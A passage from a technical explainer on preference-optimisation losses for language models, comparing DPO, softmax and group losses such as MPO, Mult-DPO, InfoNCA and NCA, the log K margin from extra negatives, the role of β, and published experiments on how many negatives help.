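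With averaged scores, setting the derivatives to zero gives a different result, corresponding to 62%, 34% and 4% for A, B and C. The scaled gap between A and B shrinks from 0.69 to 0.60, while the gap between B and C doubles from 1.10 to 2.21. The order is still right, but βΔ no longer represents a difference in reward.

Chen, He and colleagues argue that losses that combine pairs of responses, unlike their own loss, are not guaranteed to reach the optimal model. This objection holds when the preference labels come from one fixed order derived from ratings, as in their UltraFeedback experiments, because every preference then looks certain and the ideal reward gaps between responses are infinite. If the labels instead vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, a loss summed over pairs has the same optimum as DPO.

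### Several chosen responses

When a prompt has several good responses, the developer must also decide how they share the upward push. MPO, from Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, uses the probability that a single pick from the whole group falls on any of the chosen responses. With p_i = exp(βs_i) / Σ_j exp(βs_j) for each response's share,

L = −log ρ, where ρ is the sum of p_i over the chosen responses

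The loss pushes a negative's score down with strength p_i and a chosen response's score up with strength (p_i/ρ) · (1 − ρ). A chosen response with a high score therefore gets a stronger push than one with a low score. One very probable chosen response is enough to make the loss small.

The exact Plackett-Luce probability that every chosen response outranks every negative is much harder to compute. As Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, show, it requires a sum over all orders of the chosen responses, which is 40,320 terms for eight of them. A rewritten version needs 2^k terms for k chosen responses, or 256 here, but this still grows exponentially. They replace it with an upper bound on the exact loss,

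L = −Σ log p_i, summed over the chosen responses

which is S-DPO when there is only one. The chosen responses now compete with one another as well as with the negatives, and the loss pushes one of them down if its share exceeds 1/k.

A group with two chosen responses at βs = 2 and 0 and one negative at 0 shows the effect. Positive numbers in the table mean training raises the scaled score.

| Loss | Leading chosen response | Lagging chosen response | Negative |
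| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPO | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.11 |
| Averaged pairs | +0.06 | +0.25 | −0.31 |
| Averaged scores | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.27 |
| Mult-DPO | −0.57 | +0.79 | −0.21 |

MPO barely raises the chosen response that is tied with the negative, although that is the one that needs raising. Mult-DPO raises it most, but does so by lowering the other chosen response. The exact Plackett-Luce loss would never lower a chosen response, because raising any of them makes the desired order more likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that their bound is off by at most (k − 1) · log(1 + A/B), where A and B are the sums of exp(βs) over the chosen responses and the negatives. Successful training increases A/B, so this guarantee weakens as the model improves. They note that harder negatives make the guarantee tighter.

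Gupta and colleagues also propose a weighted version, W-MPO. It splits the responses at the prompt's mean rating and adds a bonus to each scaled score, proportional to the distance between the response's rating and that mean. The main text uses the absolute distance, which gives very good and very bad responses more influence. An appendix instead uses the signed distance, which raises the chosen responses' scores and lowers the negatives' scores inside the loss, as if the model had already separated them. The loss therefore pushes clearly different groups apart less overall. With two responses, this amounts to a negative target margin that grows with the rating gap, the reverse of ODPO.

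### Losses that use the ratings themselves

A response rated 7 out of 10 counts as a plain negative in the softmax loss if another response has an 8. InfoNCA, one of two losses from Chen, He and colleagues, turns the ratings r_i into target shares and trains the model's shares toward them:

q_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

L = −Σ_i q_i · log p_i

The push on a scaled score is q_i − p_i, which reaches zero at a finite point, when the difference between two scaled scores equals the rating difference divided by α. MPO's loss has no such point and keeps falling until the negatives have no probability left. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it separates the two groups more clearly.

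As α approaches zero, the best response's target share approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The sum then keeps only one term, −log p_w, which is the softmax loss. With two responses this becomes

−log [exp(βs_w) / (exp(βs_w) + exp(βs_l))] = −log σ(βΔ)

which is DPO. With two responses and a larger α, InfoNCA has the same form as MMPO, which trains toward a probability derived from the rating gap.

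NCA, the second loss, compares each response with a fixed level instead of with the other responses. For n responses,

L = −Σ_i [q_i · log σ(βs_i) + (1/n) · log σ(−βs_i)]

The first term raises a response's score and the second lowers it. They balance at βs_i = log(n · q_i), which is positive if the response's target share is above average. The table applies both losses to four responses with α = 1, starting from equal scores.

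| Rating | Target share | First push, softmax loss | First push, InfoNCA | Final βs, NCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.704 | +0.75 | +0.45 | +1.04 |
| 7 | 0.259 | −0.25 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.035 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −1.96 |
| 2 | 0.002 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −4.96 |

At first, InfoNCA barely changes the probability of the second-best response, while the softmax loss lowers it as strongly as that of the worst. Under both InfoNCA and NCA, the other three responses end up 1, 3 and 6 below the best. But InfoNCA fixes only these gaps, so all four responses could become less probable without increasing the loss. NCA also fixes the absolute level, and at its optimum the best response is at least as probable as under the reference model.

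Both losses depend on how well the ratings are calibrated. If a rater gives only ratings from 6 to 8, the targets become much more even, and the developer has to lower α to compensate. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection to InfoNCA. MPO needs only the division into two groups, although W-MPO also uses the numerical ratings.

### Why do larger groups need more memory?

A network computes its output in a forward pass and stores the intermediate values, called activations, because the backward pass needs them to compute the gradient. In all of these losses except NCA, the gradient with respect to one response's score depends on the scores of the others. The obvious implementation therefore runs every response forward, computes the loss, and then runs one backward pass through all of them, so it has to hold the whole group's activations in memory until then. Each response adds only its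 own activations, so memory should grow roughly in proportion to group size, although Leng and colleagues write in their introduction that it grows exponentially.

When the loss is an average over pairs, a developer can avoid this by processing one pair at a time. But eight chosen responses and eight negatives make 64 pairs, and each response goes through the model eight times.

Leng and colleagues' method works for all the group losses they tested. It relies on the chain rule. With u_i = βs_i,

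∇L = Σ_i c_i · ∇u_i, where c_i = ∂L/∂u_i

Each coefficient c_i can be calculated from the scores without activations, so the method first runs all the responses forward without storing activations and calculates the coefficients. In the three-negative example with the softmax loss, they are −0.43 for the chosen response and 0.345, 0.077 and 0.010 for the negatives. The method then treats the coefficients as constants and runs each response forward and backward separately, with c_i · u_i as its loss. After each response, it can discard the activations and keep only the accumulated gradient. The optimiser updates the model after the whole group is finished.

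The resulting gradient matches that of the original loss, apart from rounding, and peak memory hardly depends on the group size. This let Leng and colleagues train models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on groups of 16 responses, each up to 8,192 tokens long. *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup* (2021) had already used the same idea for models that learn to match related texts, where the loss for one example depends on the whole batch.

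The method needs one extra forward pass per response. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the total. It adds about a quarter if the developer already saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass, as Leng and colleagues did. The method reproduces only first derivatives, which is enough for Adam, but an optimiser that uses second derivatives could behave differently.

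## How do the number of negatives, the target margin and β trade off?

In the softmax loss, each extra negative increases the score gap between the chosen response and the negatives at which the gradient becomes small. If all K negatives have the same score, they have exactly the same effect as one negative with a target margin of log K. β is a less exact substitute, because it also changes how quickly the gradient shrinks as the gap grows and how far the final model moves from the reference model.

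### K equal negatives add a margin of log K

Suppose the chosen response leads each of K negatives by the same gap Δ. The sum in the softmax loss then has K identical terms, so

L = log(1 + K · exp(−βΔ)) = log(1 + exp(−(βΔ − log K))) = −log σ(βΔ − log K)

This is the DPO loss with a target margin of log K, or (log K)/β in units of the score. If the loss already has a target margin γ, the total is γ + log K.

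Every response has a score of 0 at the start of DPO training, so the scores are equal. If the negatives are copies of one response, their scores also stay equal during training.

| K | log K | Margin in score units, β = 0.1 | Margin in score units, β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 20.8 | 1.04 |
| 15 | 2.71 | 27.1 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 41.6 | 2.08 |

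The third column applies to DPO's score and the fourth to SimPO's. Over a 200-token response, DPO's 20.8 is about 0.10 per token, whereas SimPO's 1.04 is already a per-token average. With eight negatives, SimPO would therefore need a per-token margin about ten times as large as DPO's. That margin would also exceed every one that Meng and colleagues selected for SimPO, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.80 in score units.

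The γ = 1.6 that worked best for Mistral-Base has the same effect as about five equal negatives, because e^1.6 ≈ 5. A developer who moved that model from one negative to eight would have to lower γ to 1.6 − ln 8 ≈ −0.48 to keep the total margin at 1.6.

Rawat, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces*, derived a closely related result for classifiers that choose among a very large number of labels. To save computation, such a classifier compares the correct label y with only m sampled wrong ones. If the sampler picks a wrong label y′ with probability q(y′), and the loss multiplies its term by a weight w, the expected loss is at most

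log(1 + Σ m · q(y′) · w · exp(f(y′) − f(y)))

where f is the classifier's score and the sum runs over all the wrong labels. The logarithm of m · q(y′) · w is then the target margin between y and y′. With w = 1 it contains log m, which corresponds to log K above. With w = 1/m, a common choice, m drops out of the margin. More samples then only make the loss less noisy, with a mean squared error that falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

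The margin also contains log q(y′), so a label that the sampler picks often must score further below the positive label. For language models, a response often sampled as a negative would therefore get a larger margin than a rare one.

### Unequal negatives

Negatives usually differ in score once training is under way. Write Δ_min for the gap to the hardest negative, the one with the highest score. The softmax loss is then

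L = −log σ(βΔ_min − log K_eff), with K_eff = Σ exp(−β(Δ_i − Δ_min))

K_eff is the effective number of negatives. The hardest negative counts as 1 and the others count for less, so K_eff lies between 1 and K. The table shows four negatives with gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| β | Hardest negative's share of the weight | K_eff | Margin log K_eff | Margin in score units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
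| 0.01 | 29% | 3.46 | 1.24 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 1.55 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

When β is large, the loss depends almost entirely on the hardest negative, so adding easier ones changes almost nothing. As β gets smaller, the weights of the negatives become nearly equal and the loss approaches the averaged-scores loss with a margin of log K. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) describes the same limits for the softmax in recommender systems, where a large inverse temperature turns it into a maximum and a small one makes it more uniform.

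Raising β removes part of the margin that extra negatives added. The margin in score units shrinks because it is divided by β and because K_eff falls as β rises.

Averaging over pairs removes the shift altogether. With equal gaps,

−(1/K) · Σ log σ(βΔ) = −log σ(βΔ)

for any K, and the same is true if one averages the scores first. In these losses, more negatives mean that training pushes down more kinds of response, but each pair still needs the same gap. If the code sums the pair losses instead of averaging them, every gradient becomes K times larger. Adam largely cancels this factor as long as all prompts have the same number of negatives.

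*DynamicPO* (2026) reports tests of recommendation models with up to 19 negatives. DMPO, the averaged-scores loss, performed worse beyond a certain number of negatives, even though its training loss kept falling. S-DPO, the softmax loss, was more robust. An excessive log K margin can't have caused DMPO's decline, because DMPO has no such margin.

### Can β make up for extra negatives?

With one negative and β = 0.1, the gradient weight falls to 0.1 at a gap of (log 9)/0.1 = 22.0. With eight equal negatives and the same β, their total weight falls to 0.1 at a gap of (log 9 + log 8)/0.1 = 42.8. Raising β to about 0.195 for the eight negatives brings this gap back to 22.0, but at every other gap their total weight still differs from the weight of one negative at β = 0.1.

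| Score gap | K = 1, β = 0.1 | K = 8, β = 0.1 | K = 8, β = 0.195 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.003 |

When the gap is zero, β has no effect on the weight, so changing it can't undo the rise from 0.50 to 0.89. For pairs in the wrong order, a higher β increases the weight. A target margin of −log 8 would restore the first column exactly, provided the negatives have equal scores.

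Raising β also lowers the gap at which DPO settles for a given preference rate. If people prefer one response 75% of the time, that gap is log 3/β, which is 11.0 for β = 0.1 and 5.6 for β = 0.195. A higher β therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, whether or not the developer wanted that.

Chen, Tan and colleagues tested S-DPO by varying the number of negatives, K, from 1 to 15 with β = 1, and β from 0.1 to 5 with K = 3. Low values of β led to more invalid recommendations and fewer correct ones, while very high values kept the model from learning the ranking, so they chose β = 1. They did not vary K and β together, so their results don't show whether the best β rises with the number of negatives. The β sweep also mixes several effects. As β rose from 0.1 to 5, the margin for three equal negatives fell from 11 to 0.2 in score units, the loss concentrated more on the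 hardest negative, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model increased.

A cleaner experiment would be to train the model twice with eight negatives, once as usual and once with a target margin of −log 8. If the benefit of the extra negatives disappeared in the second run, most of it must have come from the margin. If the benefit remained, the content of the extra responses would be the better explanation.

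### How much extra training are the negatives worth?

The time equivalence below is derived for an idealised case, not measured. Like the earlier growth law for a single pair, it assumes that training can move every response's score freely and that all scores start at 0.

Let W be the total weight on K equal negatives. Gradient descent raises the chosen response's score in proportion to W, and lowers each negative's score in proportion to W/K. Every gap therefore grows in proportion to W · (1 + 1/K). With W = K/(K + e^(βΔ)), and with time in the same units as before,

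dΔ/dt = β · ((K + 1)/2) / (K + e^(βΔ))

For K = 1 this is DPO's equation. Substituting u = e^(βΔ) and integrating from Δ = 0 gives

u + K · log u = β²t · (K + 1)/2 + 1

Once u is much larger than K · log u, the second term hardly matters, and

Δ ≈ (1/β) · log(β²t · (K + 1)/2)

So training on K negatives eventually produces the same gap as training on one negative for (K + 1)/2 times as long. For K = 8, the factor is 4.5.

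A target margin of log 8 with a single negative has a larger effect than eight separate negatives. A margin of γ has the same effect as multiplying the amount of training by e^γ, which here is 8, whereas each of the eight negatives receives only an eighth of the downward push. If they were eight copies of one response, pushing down one copy would push down all of them, and the factor would again be 8. The table uses β = 0.1.

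| Training time t | One negative | Eight separate negatives | One negative with γ = log 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 30.7 | 39.1 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 89.8 |

The gap initially grows at a speed of β/2 for any number K of separate negatives, because the larger total weight exactly offsets the smaller push on each negative. Extra negatives only delay the point at which this growth slows. A target margin speeds up growth from the first step, at least under plain gradient descent.

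A step with K negatives also takes more computation than a step with one negative, by the same factor of (K + 1)/2, because it processes K + 1 responses instead of two. Late in training, the softmax loss therefore widens the gap no more per unit of computation than a longer run on one pair would, but it widens the gap to K negatives instead of one. As Chen, Tan and colleagues point out, it also takes less computation than training on K separate pairs, because the chosen response goes through the model once instead of K times. For eight negatives, that means 9 responses instead of 16.

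In a real model, where the responses share parameters, the factor of 4.5 is at best a rough guide.

### Does the number of negatives change the final solution?

The answer depends on how the negatives arise. Suppose the chosen response is a draw from a distribution p, and each of the K negatives is an independent draw from another distribution q, all for the same prompt. If someone shuffles the K + 1 responses, the probability that response i is the one from p is

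(p(y_i)/q(y_i)) / Σ_j (p(y_j)/q(y_j))

by Bayes' rule. The model's own estimate of this probability is exp(βs_i) / Σ_j exp(βs_j), and the softmax loss is lowest, on average, when the estimate is correct. The optimum is therefore

s(y) = (1/β) · log(p(y)/q(y)) + constant

where the constant may differ between prompts. K does not appear in it.

This is the principle of noise-contrastive estimation, which learns about a distribution by telling its samples apart from noise. Chen, He and colleagues prove a version for language models. In their theorem, the negatives come from the reference model and the positive example comes from the ideal model that the KL-penalised objective defines. With unlimited model capacity, the optimum is the reward divided by a temperature, plus a constant, for any number of candidates. Their practical loss doesn't fully share this property, because it estimates a normalising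 constant from only K + 1 responses, and the estimate is less accurate when K is small.

#### Why doesn't the log K margin distort the result?

We saw earlier that a fixed target margin makes the model overstate how often people prefer one response to another. Using K negatives also creates a margin, but its optimum is correct. To see the difference, suppose that 75% of the chosen responses are A and 25% are B, while the negatives are split equally between A and B.

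| Loss | Fitted βΔ | Implied preference for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One negative | 1.10 | 75% |
| Eight negatives | 1.10 | 75% |
| One negative, γ = log 8 | 2.78 | 94% |
| Many negatives, each term divided by K | 0.74 | 68% |

When nine candidates are equally good, each has a 1 in 9 chance of being the chosen one, and the log K term, with K = 8 negatives, accounts for this. With one negative and a target margin of γ = log 8, the loss also gives the chosen response a 1 in 9 chance at equal scores, although the true chance is 1 in 2. The model then has to widen the score gap to compensate.

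The last row gives the limit of large K when the loss uses weights w = 1/K, which cancel the log K margin. The required gap then no longer depends on K, but the model understates the preference. Rawat and colleagues likewise find that these weights don't reproduce the full softmax loss in classification. To reproduce it, the weights must be 1/(m · q(y′)), which corrects for how often the sampler picks each label.

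#### β does change the solution

With DPO's score, the optimum corresponds to the model

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p(y|x)/q(y|x))^(1/β)

If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the negatives, then with β = 0.1 its probability rises by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, relative to a response that is equally common in both. With β = 0.2 the factor is 32. If β = 1 and the negatives come from the reference model, the solution is π = p, so the model reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses.

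A developer can therefore add negatives without moving this optimum, but can't offset their effect on the gradient by raising β without moving it.

#### When the assumptions fail

The result requires the negatives to be independent draws from q. In ordinary preference data, a negative is not a random draw, because someone compares several responses from the same source and the losers become the negatives. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. It derives DPO as the one-negative case of InfoNCE, the usual name for the softmax loss in contrastive learning, by assuming that the rejected response is a draw from the reference model. But in the data it describes, both responses typically come from the reference model and annotators choose which to reject.

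If the annotators' choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, the optimum does not depend on the number of negatives, K, because the softmax loss recovers the differences in reward. If a reward model instead always picks the best of K + 1 samples, a larger K makes the chosen response better on average, so changing K changes the data as well as the loss.

The distributions also have to overlap, because the ideal score is infinite for any response that p can produce and q cannot. Long responses from two different models can come close to having no overlap, because small differences in style add up over hundreds of tokens and reliably show which model wrote the text. The Olmo 3 preference data may be an example, since its chosen responses come from a large Qwen model and its rejected ones from a small one.

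If each prompt has only one chosen response, a model that can fit every prompt separately has no finite optimum, just as with pairs. The independence from K matters only to the extent that the model treats similar prompts alike. A model that memorises its training set is better described by how the gap grows over time, which does depend on K.

### β also changes the size of each step

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the gap Δ is −β · σ(−βΔ), so β appears twice. Kruzhilov separates the two roles. The β in front of the logistic function multiplies the step size. The β inside it sets how sharply the weight σ(−βΔ) responds to the gap, and equals λ/s, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the reference model and s is the amount of noise in the annotators' judgements. Preference data can't separate λ from s, because only their ratio enters the loss.

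With plain gradient descent, a smaller β therefore makes the gradient persist to larger gaps but start out weaker. When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3 with β between 0.0005 and 0.01, the initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. The next table gives results on held-out pairs for a wider range of β at the same learning rate.

| β | KL divergence from the reference, per token | Mean score gap |
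| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The KL divergence from the reference model peaks near β = 0.0025, not at the smallest β tested, so β does more than penalise departure from the reference model. Under Kruzhilov's stopping rule, training on a pair ends once its gradient falls below a tolerance c. This rule would produce a peak at β ≈ 4.6c and prevent any training when β is below 2c.

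The peak is clear, but the second prediction is too strong. With c at about 0.0006, training should fail for β below 0.0012. Yet the run with β = 0.0005 reached a mean gap of 16, larger than in the run with β = 0.3. Kruzhilov also estimated c from the same sweep, so the match between the predicted and observed peak is not an independent test.

#### The centred loss

To separate the two roles, Kruzhilov proposed a centred version of the DPO loss in August 2026:

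L = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βΔ))/2)

Dividing by β removes the factor of β from the gradient, which becomes −σ(−βΔ). The 2 makes the loss zero at Δ = 0. Neither change moves the optimum. With plain gradient descent, the centred loss makes the same updates as DPO if its learning rate is β times DPO's.

Experiments are consistent with this. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the centred loss (p = 0.63). Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the centred loss produces better models than a well-tuned DPO run.

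More usefully, it lets developers compare loss values between runs with different β. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the gap Δ, so β = 0.01 with a gap of 100 and β = 0.02 with a gap of 50 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved twice as far. Kruzhilov produced such a case on UltraFeedback by doubling β and halving the learning rate, and averaged the figures over four seeds.

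| β | Learning rate | Final DPO loss on held-out pairs | KL per token | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

The losses are almost identical, but the win rates differ by 14 points, so choosing β by the value of the DPO loss would be unreliable. (The judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so these win rates aren't comparable with those from GPT-4 Turbo.) In a shorter comparison of the same two settings with the centred loss, the final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0. This difference shows that one model had moved further, but not which model is better.

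Softmax losses with different numbers of negatives have the same problem, because they start at log(K + 1), which is 0.69 for one negative and 2.20 for eight. Kruzhilov defines the centred loss for pairs. A natural extension, again a derivation, is

L = (1/β) · [log(1 + Σ exp(−βΔ_i)) − log(K + 1)]

The loss starts at zero for every K, and its limits match those described for unequal negatives. As β goes to zero, the loss approaches −Σ Δ_i/(K + 1), which weights all the negatives equally. As β grows, it approaches max(0, −Δ_min), a zero-margin hinge loss on the hardest negative.

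#### Does this matter with Adam?

In most preference training, β's effect on step size is unimportant because Adam cancels any factor common to all gradients. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in Adam's denominator, usually 10^(−8), becomes significant. Kruzhilov estimates that for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, this constant would halve the first updates at a β of about 6.5 × 10^(−7). DPO typically uses a β between 0.01 and 0.2, which is at least ten thousand times larger.

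The factor does matter if a developer adds another term to the loss, such as a supervised loss on the chosen responses. Lowering β then weakens the preference term relative to the added term, and Adam doesn't correct this because it rescales only their combined gradient.

### Why the best temperature depends on K in embedding learning

The same softmax loss is standard in contrastive learning of embeddings, where a network learns to turn images or texts into vectors that are similar for matching items and dissimilar for all other pairs. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. Practitioners divide it by a temperature τ, so β = 1/τ.

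Because the score has bounds, the gap between a match and a negative can't exceed 2. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning*, consider a match with cosine C and N − 1 negatives with cosine −C, for which the loss is

log(1 + (N − 1) · exp(−2C/τ))

This is the log K identity again, with K = N − 1 and a gap of 2C. With τ = 0.25, the largest possible value of βΔ is 8, where the total weight on the negatives is 0.0003 for one negative and 0.005 for fifteen. The gradient on an already perfect solution is therefore about fifteen times as large with fifteen negatives. Lowering τ to about 0.19 would bring the weight back to 0.0003. Kim and Kim conclude that no single temperature suits every number of candidates. They base this on the gradient formula rather than on training runs with different N, but it is consistent with the best temperatures they collect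 from earlier work, which range from 0.07 to 0.5.

A large batch makes the conflict more obvious. With 32,767 negatives, log K is 10.4, which is more than the maximum βΔ of 8 at τ = 0.25. Even with a perfect match and perfectly opposite negatives, the total weight on the negatives would be 0.92. With τ = 0.07, the maximum βΔ rises to 28.6, which exceeds log K by enough to fit the margin.

The example also overstates the available gap, because many items can't all point in opposite directions from one another. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) recall in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that, with enough dimensions, the best arrangement for a fixed temperature is a regular simplex, in which all items are equally far apart. For 16 items, the cosine between any two is then −1/15, so the largest gap is 1.07 instead of 2. At τ = 0.25, fifteen negatives still have a total weight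 of 0.17 in this arrangement.

A language model's scores have no upper limit, so the gap can grow by the extra (log K)/β, and developers don't have to raise β to make room for more negatives. Kim and Kim remove the limit on embedding scores by replacing the division by τ with an inverse hyperbolic tangent, which maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto the whole number line. On five benchmarks, their loss did about as well as a tuned temperature or better.

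Another option is to learn the temperature during training. Bangachev and colleagues analyse this for the softmax loss and for a sigmoid loss that treats each pair separately and also learns a bias. If every match scores higher than its negatives by some positive amount, increasing the inverse temperature can bring the softmax loss arbitrarily close to zero. For the sigmoid loss, a single threshold must also separate all the matches from all the non-matches. In either case, the number of negatives no longer restricts which arrangements can approach zero loss, because βΔ eventually exceeds log K for any K as β grows.

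Learning β during training would not work well for DPO. Once every chosen response scored slightly higher than its negatives, raising β would bring the loss toward zero without further changing what the model writes. That is acceptable in retrieval, where only the order of the results matters. In preference optimisation, the size of the gap determines how much the probabilities of the responses change, so developers set β themselves.

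## Do more negatives make better models?

In most published tests, language models trained with several negatives per prompt did better than models trained with one. The gains tend to level off between four and eight negatives. Most of these tests also changed something else, usually the amount of computation and often the quality of the chosen responses, so it is hard to say how much the extra negatives contribute by themselves.

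### How much does one choice among many responses reveal?

Statistical theory predicts only a modest benefit. Suppose someone wants to rank n responses and can repeatedly ask annotators to pick the best of a small group. Saha and Gopalan (2019) studied this problem under the Plackett-Luce model in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*. To get the ranking right to within a tolerance ε, with probability 1 − δ, the number of queries needed in the worst case is of the order of

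(n/ε²) · log(n/δ)

The size of the group does not appear in this formula, so asking annotators for the best of nine is essentially no better than asking for the better of two. If they instead rank the top m, the number of queries needed falls by a factor of m.

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, here the differences in reward between responses. For k responses of equal quality, picking the best one gives 2(k − 1)/k times as much information as one pairwise comparison. That is 1.5 times for four responses and 1.8 times for nine, and it never exceeds 2. Picking the best of nine shows that it beats the other eight, but not how those eight rank against each other. Ranking the top three of nine gives about as much information as 5 pairwise comparisons, and ranking all nine gives about as much as 12.

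Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied full rankings in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assuming that the reward is a linear function of known features. Under this assumption, a reward model converges on the true reward whether it is fitted to the whole ranking or to the pairs within it. With enough data, the estimate from the whole ranking is more precise.

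These results concern the number of verdicts, which matters when people supply them. In preference training, a reward model often ranks the responses, so verdicts are easy to get, and the trained model has to generalise to new prompts. Extra negatives could still help in that setting by showing the model more kinds of bad response, a possible benefit that the theory doesn't cover.

### Can extra negatives replace extra pairs?

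*Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-Contrast, a method that needs no preference judgements on individual pairs. It uses the target answers from supervised fine-tuning as chosen responses and samples 32 or 64 more answers from the fine-tuned model. An embedding model then removes the samples most similar to the target, since those are the most likely to be good. Each remaining sample becomes the negative in an ordinary DPO pair with the target.

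Their theorem says how many ordinary pairs the extra negatives can replace. It treats each response's contribution to a training step as random, with variance σ₁² for chosen responses and σ₂² for negatives. If the contributions are uncorrelated, the noise in the average step is

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/l for l separate pairs

σ₁² + σ₂²/m for one chosen response with m negatives

Adding negatives shrinks only the second term, so one chosen response is worth at most 1 + σ₂²/σ₁² pairs. If σ₂ is three times σ₁, the limit is 10 pairs. Eight negatives are then worth 4.7 pairs, and 16 are worth 6.4.

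The limit depends on σ₂ being much larger than σ₁. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that good answers to a prompt resemble one another, while bad answers can go wrong in many ways. But extra pairs normally bring new prompts, and good answers to different prompts differ a great deal, which would raise σ₁ and lower the limit. Their general formula also allows a correlation between the chosen response and the negatives, but omits the correlation this creates among the negatives. With σ₂ = 3σ₁ and a correlation above 1/6, the formula gives an impossible negative variance for large m.

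The experiments tested the method on Mistral 7B with three datasets of 16,000 to 18,000 prompts each. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that a reward model preferred to the target.

| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat data | MT-Bench, Nectar data | Win rate, HH-RLHF data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
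| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

The first negative brought most of the improvement. On Nectar, it added 0.50 points to the MT-Bench score, and the next 15 together added 0.13. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a difference of 0.13 is weak evidence. The rise from 82.3% to 85.5% on HH-RLHF is based on about 2,600 dialogues and is probably real. On six standard knowledge and reasoning tests, the average score hardly changed with the number of negatives.

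Self-Contrast did about as well as DPO trained on three times as many labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may need more negatives in total to match a given number of labelled pairs, so it saves on labelling rather than on training. "Feedback-free" doesn't quite fit the Nectar runs, because their targets are the top-ranked of seven responses.

### Groups of up to 16 responses

The broadest comparison on general-purpose language models is the set of GroupDPO experiments that Leng and colleagues published in April 2026. They collected responses from 16 models of very different sizes, scored them with a reward model, and put the highest-scoring responses in a chosen group and the lowest-scoring ones in a negative group. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models trained on eight chosen responses and eight negatives per prompt, and the 32-billion-parameter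 OLMo 3.1 model trained on four of each. Every loss used length-normalised scores and included a likelihood term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen responses.

The table gives average scores over 15 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following (13 for Gemma).

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
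| Chosen responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, one random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Groups, averaged scores | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| Groups, MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Groups, averaged pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Groups, softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

In Leng and colleagues' experiments, groups beat a single random pair on both OLMo models, by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the smaller model and 1.0 to 3.1 on the larger. On Gemma, no group loss did better than a random pair, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that groups consistently beat single pairs.

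The gains are also concentrated in mathematics. On the 32B model, group losses raised the mathematics average from 52.8 to between 57.7 and 59.8. On the other nine tests, DPO with a random pair averaged 59.0, and three of the four group losses scored lower.

DPO on the best and worst responses is a stronger baseline that removes much of the groups' advantage. Groups lead this baseline by 0.4 to 1.5 points on the 7B model. On the 32B model, the baseline ties with the softmax loss and beats averaged scores. The baseline may also have been tuned less, since its reported results all use β = 2, while the other rows for the two smaller models show the best of four values of β. Much of the gain from groups over a random pair may therefore come from the larger difference in quality between some of their responses, which a single well-chosen pair can also provide.

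#### Where the gain levels off

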